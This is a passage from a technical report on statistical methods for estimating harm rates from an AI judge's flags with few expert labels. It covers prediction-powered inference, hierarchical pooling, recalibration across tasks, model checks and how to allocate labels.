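In this method, the other cells affect only how much the analyst trusts the flag rate, whereas the hierarchical model pulls each cell toward the other cells' rates. As the number of cells grows, the method's average squared error becomes at least as low as with any fixed ω, including ω = 0, which returns the raw flag rates, and a very large ω, which returns the unshrunk estimates. The guarantee assumes the cells are exchangeable and covers only the error averaged over cells.

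Li and Ignatiadis tested the method on star ratings for 200 food products, using two versions of the language model BERT, and on the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups of galaxy images. They gave the method 20% of the labels in each product or group and used the full data as the truth. Errors are mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000.

| Data and predictor | Labels alone | Raw predictions | Prediction-powered, tuned λ | Adaptive shrinkage |
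|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, basic BERT | 24.3 | 41.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Reviews, BERT trained on other products' reviews | 24.3 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Galaxies | 2.07 | 7.20 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Adaptive shrinkage had the lowest average error in every case, whether the raw predictions were good or bad. For galaxies, its average error was 13% lower than without shrinkage, but 67.3% of its individual estimates were closer to the truth than estimates from the labels alone, compared with 67.7% without shrinkage. Some individual estimates would be worse by chance under any method, so these percentages don't measure the harm from shrinkage. They do show that average error can fall without more cells improving.

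This weakness would show up with an AI judge that misses harm. In the earlier invented domain, 10% of responses are harmful, but the judge's sensitivity is 0.40 and it flags only 5.8%. With 40 labels, the prediction-powered estimate centres on 10% with a standard error of about 4 points. Suppose the other cells resemble the 4% example above, where the flag rate is only 1.3 points above the harm rate. The method then sets a small ω, and the weak domain's own estimate gets only about 9% of the weight, so the result centres on about 6.2%. The method relies on the flag rate more in this domain than in the other cells because the domain's own estimate is noisy, even though the flag rate is least trustworthy here.

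Li and Ignatiadis leave intervals to later work and suggest aiming for correct coverage on average across problems. Intervals that meet this goal could still have poor coverage in an unusual domain.

### Learning a recalibration from other tasks

Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, share information before the correction instead of after it. Their judge gives a score between 0 and 1. Their first algorithm, GREPPI, fits a curve from the judge's score to the expected human label, using the labels from every task except the target. It converts the target task's scores with that curve and then applies prediction-powered inference using the target's own labels. Because the curve is fitted without the target's labels, a curve that suits the target badly widens the interval but doesn't bias the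 estimate, provided that λ is fixed in advance.

A second algorithm, AREPPI, protects against tasks that differ too much. It splits the target's labels into two halves and fits a local curve on one half. It then blends this curve with the curve from the other tasks, choosing the blend that correlates best with the labels. The blended curve converts the scores in the other half, and then the halves swap roles. In simulations with very different tasks, AREPPI had a lower error than GREPPI once it had enough labels.

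The test on real data was an audit of election answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each of 72 tasks compared one model's answers to 186 questions under two versions of the prompt, which differed in the race or political party they stated for the user, if any. GPT-5-mini scored how similar each pair of answers was in meaning. People rated 40 of the pairs in each task, with five ratings for nearly every pair. GREPPI gave the narrowest intervals, and AREPPI's became nearly as narrow as the number of human labels grew.

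Nobody rated all 186 questions, so Emmenegger and colleagues couldn't check whether these intervals contained the truth. They ran that check with GPT-5-mini's scores in place of the human ratings and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With few labels, every method's intervals missed the truth too often when the same labels were used to tune λ. Fixing λ at 1 improved coverage and barely raised GREPPI's error, so they fixed it at 1 in the human study too. This makes the human results harder to interpret, because part of GREPPI's advantage over plain prediction-powered inference could come from rescaling the scores, which a tuned λ would also have done.

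### Why a yes-or-no verdict leaves little to share

Emmenegger and colleagues prove that an affine recalibration, which only multiplies the score by a constant a and adds a constant b, brings no gain in large samples when λ is tuned. Adding b shifts the average score equally among all responses and among the labelled ones, so b cancels in the difference between the two averages. Multiplying by a scales that difference by a, but tuning divides λ by a, so the estimate is unchanged.

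A gain is possible only if the average expert label is a curved function of the score. With n labels among N responses, the largest possible reduction in variance is

(1/n) × (1 − n/N) × S² × (R² − ρ²)

where S² is the variance of the expert labels, R² is the share of that variance that the best curve explains, and ρ² is the share that the best straight line explains.

A yes-or-no verdict has only two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points. Every function of the verdict alone is therefore affine, so R² equals ρ² and no gain is possible. Chen and colleagues likewise show that for yes-or-no labels and verdicts, a tuned λ already gives the smallest possible large-sample variance.

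The same problem arises if an analyst uses the hierarchical model to predict each response's probability of harm and then corrects the predictions with the cell's own labels. If the predictions within a cell depend only on the verdict, they are also affine functions of it, so the correction with a tuned λ removes everything the model learned from other cells.

When the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and the sample is small, other cells can still help by supplying λ. Taking λ = 0.63 from the other cells, instead of tuning it on 50 labels, keeps the estimate exactly unbiased, and a poor choice of λ only widens the interval. In the cell with four harmful labels, the resulting estimate is 9.3%.

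A larger gain needs graded scores. Suppose a judge calls 90% of responses clearly harmless, 7% doubtful and 3% clearly harmful, and the true harmful shares of these groups are 0.5%, 15% and 83%. The harm rate is then 4%. With 50 labels, the tuned estimate has these standard errors:

| What the analyst uses | Standard error |
|---|---|
| A verdict that flags doubtful and clearly harmful responses | 2.3 points |
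| Grades scored 0, 1 and 2 | 2.0 points |
| A verdict that flags only clearly harmful responses | 1.9 points |
| Grades recalibrated with the true harmful shares | 1.9 points |

Recalibration improves considerably on the looser verdict, but a well-chosen threshold does almost as well (1.95 points against 1.87 before rounding). Features of the response, such as its length or whether it begins with a refusal, could also help if they predict harm among responses with the same verdict. Labels from other cells would help estimate that relationship only if it were similar there.

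### Carrying a judge's calibration between domains

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tests how well a judge's scores keep their meaning across domains without later correction. Eight small open-weight judges stated the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including mathematics, coding, reading comprehension and summarisation. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8, for example, are correct. The labels recorded whether answers were correct and came from automatic rules, unit tests and a small model, so the study contains no expert judgements of harm.

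For each judge, Afrin and Shihab fitted a calibration on 24 labelled answers from one domain and applied it to another, which made 448 transfers. They compared this with a calibration fitted on 16 labels from the target domain, and tested both on 24 further answers. Temperature scaling multiplies all the log-odds by one factor, while Platt scaling also adds a constant. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so negative changes are improvements. It averaged 0.414 before calibration.

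| Method | Source of the labels | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | Target domain, 16 labels | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt | Target domain, 16 labels | −0.136 | 12% |

In the last column, Afrin and Shihab use "harm rate" to mean how often recalibration made the raw probabilities less accurate, not the share of responses that are harmful.

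Calibrating on sixteen local labels worked better than using a calibration from one other domain, with either temperature scaling or Platt scaling. The headline comparison of 9% with 34% exaggerates the benefit because it compares temperature scaling on local labels with Platt scaling on labels from another domain. When both use temperature scaling, the figures are 9% and 13%. Pooling seven domains also improved the Brier score nearly as much as the local labels did, and the intervals overlap widely, so the study gives some support to pooling when local labels are unavailable.

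Calibration borrowed from another domain harmed stronger judges more. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling from another domain made 55% of transfers worse, while 16 labels from the target domain still improved the scores on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, but this result covers only one judge and 56 transfers.

A developer also can't tell which domains can safely share a calibration by comparing how accurate the answers are in each. The difference in accuracy between domains correlated at only 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) with how much Platt scaling changed the Brier score, and at 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

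### How these methods compare with the hierarchical model

| | Hierarchical model | Prediction-powered inference in each cell | Adaptive shrinkage | Cross-task recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What other cells supply | Averages and spreads of the error rates | Nothing, or a value for λ | How far to trust the flag rate | A curve from score to expected label |
| Cell where the judge is unusually poor | Pulled toward the average cell | Centred correctly, but imprecise | Pulled toward the cell's flag rate | Centred correctly, but imprecise |
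| Cell with no expert labels | A prediction with a wide interval | No estimate | In effect, the raw flag rate | No valid correction |
| Cell with very few labels | Interval depends on the priors | Interval often too narrow | No published interval for one cell | Interval often too narrow |

The hierarchical model is more precise than prediction-powered inference in ordinary cells. In the 4% example, suppose the judge's specificity varies between cells by one percentage point and its sensitivity by eight, and both averages are known from the other cells. The corrected harm rate then has a standard error of about 1.2 points, even without any labels from the cell itself. Prediction-powered inference needs about 120 labels to match that.

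In the domain with a sensitivity of 0.40, prediction-powered inference does better than pooling, as it did in Fiedler's comparison of two tested models. Pooling gave 5.0% on average, while the prediction-powered estimate centres on the true 10%. A single sample could still easily give 5% or 15%.

Prediction-powered inference has another advantage for estimating the overall harm rate, because its errors in different cells are independent and largely average out. With forty equal cells like the 4% example and 50 labels in each, the overall standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, however much the judge's accuracy varies between cells.

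Any estimate for a cell without labels requires an assumption about how that cell resembles the others. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two domains in which every response gets the same score, but a quarter of the responses are correct in one domain and three quarters in the other. The unlabelled data look identical, so any method must give the same probability in both and be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. A hierarchical model gives an interval for a cell without labels, but only the assumption that the cells are exchangeable justifies it.

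### When there are too few labels for the interval

The guarantee for prediction-powered intervals applies to large samples, and a cell with 50 labels and a 4% harm rate is too small for it. With λ = 1, the interval's width depends on how much the judge's errors vary among the labelled responses. In such a cell, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98 makes no errors on 50 random responses about 28% of the time. If the number of judged responses is unlimited, the calculated standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at the flag rate of 5.3%. As a result, the nominal 95% interval contains the true harm rate only about 72% of the time.

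Tuning λ on the same labels is worse, because the interval then also shrinks to zero width whenever the sample contains no harmful responses, which happens in about 36% of samples. Even with λ = 1, a cell would need about 180 labels to reduce the chance of a zero-width interval to 1%, so 40 cells would need 7,200. With fewer labels, an exact interval from the expert labels alone is safer. For 2 harmful responses among 50, that interval runs from 0.5% to 13.7%.

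Published simulations with less rare outcomes show milder failures. In *No Free Lunch* (2025), which used predictions from the protein model AlphaFold, intervals with λ tuned on the same 20 labels contained the true value 87% of the time. Tuning λ on one part of the labels and correcting with another restored coverage to the level of the labels-only method, but widened the intervals. With about 20 labels, Chen and colleagues found coverage close to the nominal 90% when they calculated the intervals on the log-odds scale. But their lowest rate was 10%, and their judges had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 to 0.8, so almost every sample contained judge errors.

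Using the same few labels both to fit a recalibration curve and to correct it can do more damage. In *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, coverage fell to about 58% when a tenth of the responses had labels. GREPPI avoids this problem because its curve comes from other tasks. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also reports unstable estimates with the fewest labels in two rankings of models based on pairwise comparisons.

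As in the hierarchical model, intervals are too narrow if the analyst ignores the similarity between responses to the same prompt. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested the method on frames from video broadcasts, which are similar within a broadcast. Intervals that treated the frames as independent contained the true value only 25% to 54% of the time. Allowing for the similarity raised this coverage to between 93% and 95%, except in one setting with few labeled broadcasts, where it was 88%.

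## How can a pooled estimate be checked, and where should the next expert labels go?

A developer can use expert labels to partly test the assumptions behind a pooled estimate. They can hold out one cell's labels and see whether the model predicts them, compare the worst cell with the worst cells in simulated data, vary the hyperpriors, and simulate a domain where the judge performs poorly to see whether the model detects it. All four checks are weak when a cell has only a few harmful labels, so the choice of which responses to label next matters as much as the checks.

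### Predicting one cell from the others

For each cell in turn:

1. Remove the cell's expert labels and refit the model to the rest.
2. Draw an average and a between-cell spread from the refitted model, and from these draw a sensitivity for a new cell.
3. Simulate how many harmful responses the judge would catch, out of as many as the experts really found in the cell.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and record how often the simulated count is as low as the real one.

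The same steps work for specificity, using the harmless labels.

In the cell where the judge caught one of four harmful responses, simulations with an average sensitivity of 0.85 and a κ of 20 produce a count that low 2.1% of the time. That is rare for a single cell, but if a benchmark has 40 such cells, at least one will have a count that low 57% of the time even when the model is right about all of them. *Comment* (2008) proposes a similar check for each group and acknowledges this problem of multiple tests. A low probability is therefore a reason to label more responses in that cell.

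Refitting without a cell's labels matters because a model fitted to those labels adapts to them. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, warn that checks which use the same data twice can fail to detect clearly inappropriate models. Suppose the judge caught 8 of 20 harmful responses in a cell. Fitted without that cell's labels, the model gives a count of 8 or fewer a probability of 0.15%. Fitted with them, it gives 6.8%, and the cell no longer stands out. Bayarri and Castellanos add that a small probability from a check that reuses the data is still evidence against the model, but a large one is not reassuring.

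Statistical software often avoids refitting by reweighting the draws from the full model. Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues found in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) that this shortcut is often unreliable when a whole group is left out, because the full model's draws of the group's own parameter already reflect its data. Averaging over that parameter makes the shortcut much more reliable. *Small domain estimation of census coverage* (2022) reports a related problem with leaving out single observations when many groups (households, in that study) have only one or two observations. For a model as small as the Stan program above, 40 refits are usually practical and avoid the reweighting problem.

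The held-out probabilities can also help choose between models. For each model, the analyst adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the cells' actual results. The mixture with a 10% stand-alone weight gives one catch out of four a probability of 3.7%, against 1.9% for plain pooling. It gives four out of four a probability of 51%, against 55%. The mixture therefore gains about as much over plain pooling from one cell with one catch out of four as it loses from ten cells with four out of four.

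### Comparing the worst cell with simulated worst cells

The second check covers all the cells at once. The analyst keeps the real label counts, simulates a complete set of cells from the fitted model, and records the most extreme one. After many repetitions, the analyst checks whether the most extreme real cell falls within the range of the simulated extremes.

The simulation should use newly drawn sensitivities for every cell, as in the census study's checks, which simulate new groups, because cells simulated from the fitted sensitivities partly copy the real ones. In simulations from *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022), holding out whole groups also detected a wrong distribution of group averages better than splitting the data within groups.

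Bayarri and Castellanos measure extremeness by the largest group average. The equivalent for a judge, the lowest raw sensitivity, works badly when cells have few labels. With two harmful labels in each of 40 cells, the judge misses both in at least one cell in 69% of simulations, so a raw sensitivity of zero isn't unusual. That cell would still rank below one where the judge caught 8 of 20 harmful items, although the second is much stronger evidence against the model. The lowest probability from the first check is a better measure because it accounts for the number of labels. If the model is right, at least one of 40 cells has a probability of 0.15% or less at most about 6% of the time.

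### Varying the hyperpriors and planting a bad domain

The third check repeats the fit over a range of hyperprior scales, as Gelman and Carpenter do for the Santa Clara survey, and records the lowest and highest estimated harm rate for each cell. The scales for sensitivity, specificity and the harm rate should vary separately, because any of them can strongly affect the result. If a decision about a cell changes within the range, it depends on the choice of hyperprior, and the existing labels aren't enough to make it.

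For the fourth check, the analyst simulates a benchmark with the real label counts but gives one cell a sensitivity of 0.40 and a harm rate of 10%, then fits the model and records whether the cell's 95% interval contains 10%. Repeating this a few hundred times, with a different cell altered each time, shows how often the interval would miss the true harm rate.

A simplified version needs no simulation. It treats the average sensitivity (0.85), the specificity (0.98) and the flag rate (5.8%) as known:

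| Harmful labels in the planted cell | Interval misses the true harm rate: plain pooling, κ = 20 | Mixture, 10% stand-alone weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 18% |
| 20 | 87% | 7% |

With 50 harmful labels, plain pooling still misses 55% of the time. The mixture does far better, but its intervals are wider in ordinary cells, and the analyst should record their widths in the same simulation. A full simulation also estimates the averages and spreads from the cells, so its figures will differ from these.

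### How many harmful labels the checks need

The simplest way for a developer to distinguish a sensitivity of, say, 0.5 from one of 0.85 is to mark a cell as suspect if the judge catches no more than a set number of its harmful responses.

| Harmful labels | Suspect if the judge catches at most | Chance if sensitivity is 0.85 | Chance if sensitivity is 0.5 | Random labels needed at a 4% harm rate |
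|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.3% | 25% | 50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.2% | 31% | 100 |
| 10 | 6 | 5.0% | 83% | 250 |
| 23 | 13 | 0.1% | 80% | 575 |

For one cell chosen in advance, the developer needs at least ten harmful labels to detect the weak judge at least 80% of the time while wrongly flagging an ordinary one at most 5% of the time. If the developer tests 40 cells and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, each cell needs about 23 harmful labels, or 23,000 random labels across all 40 cells.

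These figures assume that every ordinary cell has a sensitivity of exactly 0.85. If the sensitivities instead have a spread of 8 points, the chance of suspecting an ordinary cell rises from 5.0% to 8.6% with ten labels and from 0.1% to 2.0% with 23. Some of the extra suspicion is justified, because some of those cells are somewhat weak.

A typical cell has only two harmful labels, and with so few, the rule would miss three out of four judges with a sensitivity of 0.5. A benchmark that passes the checks with this few labels may therefore still contain a domain where the judge performs poorly.

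### What to report for each cell

To assess a pooled harm rate, readers need to see how much of it comes from the cell's own labels. This row describes the cell with one catch out of four, under an invented name. The judge flags 6% of the cell's responses, and the calculations assume a known specificity of 0.98. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Cell | Harmful labels (caught) | Harmless labels (flagged) | Harm rate, no pooling | Harm rate, partial pooling | Harm rate, complete pooling | Weight on own labels | J, partial pooling | J, no pooling |
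|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, role-play | 4 (1) | 46 (1) | 17.4% (5 to 100%) | 5.5% (4.6 to 7.4%) | 4.8% | 17% | 0.73 (0.54 to 0.88) | 0.23 (−0.01 to 0.79) |

The weight for sensitivity is n/(n + κ), here 4/(4 + 20). If the model also pools specificity, the row needs a second weight, calculated from the number of harmless labels and specificity's own κ.

The row gives both a pooled and an unpooled J because readers can't use the pooled figure to detect a judge too weak for a correction. Fiedler used J for this purpose, and *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* uses the slope between judge and human scores in the same way. But with a κ of 20 and four harmful labels, the interval for the pooled J would start at 0.50 even if the judge had missed all four. The unpooled interval includes zero, so the cell's own labels can't rule out a useless judge.

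### Dividing labels between harmful and harmless responses

Lee and colleagues also use their variance formula to work out which division of a fixed number of labels gives the shortest interval. With m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful labels and a flag rate of f, their rule is

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/f − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)]

A rarer flag or a less reliable specificity calls for more harmless labels. The rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the ratio without that assumption. With a harm rate of h, it is

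m₀/m₁ = (1 − h)√[specificity × (1 − specificity)] / (h√[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)])

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98 at a 4% harm rate, 50 labels give these results:

| Division | Harmful | Harmless | Standard error of the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 25 | 25 | 3.26 points |
| Random sample | 2 | 48 | 2.63 points |
| Lee and colleagues' rule | 7 | 43 | 2.55 points |
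| Exact ratio | 5 | 45 | 2.53 points |

The rule clearly beats an even split, as it did in Lee and colleagues' simulations with 200 labels, but it barely beats a random sample, which already consists mostly of harmless responses.

The rule also doesn't help a developer find the harmful responses. An expert has to read a response to know whether it is harmful, so collecting seven harmful ones takes about 175 random labels at this harm rate. Choi and colleagues point out that this screening costs extra and leave it out of their comparison. Lee and colleagues' procedure begins with a pilot sample, and they suggest using ten harmful and ten harmless responses. In the 40-cell example, finding ten harmful ones would take five times a cell's budget.

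A good division can't make up for a weak judge either. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a judge and a tested model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Even with the ideal division and no screening costs, only six pairings needed fewer human labels because of the judge. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none did.

### The overall rate and the least certain cell

The next label should go where it most reduces the uncertainty that matters for the decision. Suppose a cell has a share w of all responses and n labels, and its estimated harm rate has variance v/n. The variance of the estimated overall rate is then the sum of w²v/n over the cells. One more label in a cell lowers this sum by about w²v/n², so the next label should go to the cell where that reduction is largest. Repeating this makes the number of labels in each cell proportional to w√v, which is called Neyman allocation.

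If the decision depends on the least certain cell, each new label should go to the cell with the largest v/n, whatever its share of responses. The number of labels in each cell then becomes proportional to v.

Suppose 90% of responses come from a common domain where the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and 10% from a rare one where it has 0.40. The harm rate is 4% and the specificity 0.98 in both. With 1,000 random labels and prediction-powered inference in each domain, the two goals lead to very different plans:

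| Goal | Labels, common domain | Labels, rare domain | Standard error, overall | Standard error, rare domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 871 | 129 | 0.44 points | 1.58 points |
| Least certain domain | 362 | 638 | 0.64 points | 0.71 points |

The best plan for the overall rate leaves the rare domain's standard error more than twice as large as it could be, so a developer who wants to publish both kinds of rate has to compromise.

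Dividing labels among groups in proportion to their size is often nearly ideal for estimating an overall rate. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with the ideal allocation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also allocates labels proportionally, but notes that this doesn't favour the more uncertain groups.

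The ideal allocation depends on v, which the developer doesn't know. Choi and colleagues estimate it from about ten pilot labels in each group, then allocate the rest. This works poorly when harm is rare. At a 4% harm rate, about two thirds of cells would show no harm in ten labels and would all get the same estimate of v. A cell with one harmful response, possibly found by chance, would get about 65% more labels than an equally large cell with none. A simple average of pilot and later labels can also be biased, because the pilot results affect how many labels follow. Choi and colleagues avoid this by using only the later labels to estimate the harm rate among responses outside the pilot.

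Taking v from the hierarchical model instead can send labels away from the cells that need them. With a κ of 20, uncertain sensitivity adds only about 0.4 points to the standard error of a 4% harm rate in a cell that no expert has labelled. The increase is this small because the model assumes that the cell resembles the others. It is safer to use standard errors from the cell's own labels, or from a mixture model that allows the cell to be unrelated to the others.

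### Finding harmful responses through the judge's flags

Experts find harmful responses much faster among those the judge has flagged. In the 4% example, the judge flags 5.3% of responses. About 64% of the flagged responses are harmful, compared with 0.6% of the unflagged ones. Neyman allocation assigns 13 of 50 labels to flagged responses and 37 to unflagged ones. The experts then find eight or nine harmful responses on average, instead of two in a random sample. The standard error of the estimated harm rate falls to about 1.4 points, from 1.9 with prediction-powered inference on a random sample.

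Weighting each label by one divided by its response's chance of selection corrects the imbalance. Suppose the cell has 10,000 responses, of which the judge flagged 532. Each of the 13 labels on flagged responses then stands for 532/13, or about 41 responses, and each of the 37 labels on unflagged responses stands for 9,468/37, or about 256.

Suppose experts find eight harmful responses among the labeled responses the judge flagged and one among those it didn't. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 8/9, or 89%. After weighting, the estimates are about 327 harmful responses caught and 256 missed, which gives a sensitivity of 56% and a harm rate of 5.8%. The single miss accounts for 2.6 percentage points of that harm rate. Choi and colleagues call the error in the raw estimate verification bias. A hierarchical model makes the same adjustment through the two binomial lines described earlier,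 which take the verdicts as given.

The adjustment works only if experts label some unflagged responses and the developer records each group's size and the number drawn from it, separately for every cell.

A few expert labels on unflagged responses still leave a wide interval. In the ordinary cell, there is a 79% chance that all 37 of these labels are harmless, and the usual formula then treats the missed harm as exactly zero. An exact 95% interval allows up to 9.5% of the unflagged responses to be harmful, which would add nine points to the harm rate. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 370 labels, all of them harmless. A judge that gives grades can make labeling more efficient. With the three-grade judge described earlier, the standard error would also be about 1.4 points if 11% of 50 labels went to clearly harmful responses, 25% to doubtful ones and 64% to clearly harmless ones.

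Expert labels on unflagged responses are particularly good at exposing a domain where the judge misses harm. In the invented domain with a 10% harm rate and a sensitivity of 0.40, the judge flags 5.8% of responses, almost the same share as in the ordinary cell. But 6.4% of the unflagged responses are harmful, ten times the share in the ordinary cell. If experts labeled 37 unflagged responses, they would find at least two harmful ones 69% of the time in the invented domain and 2% of the time in the ordinary cell.
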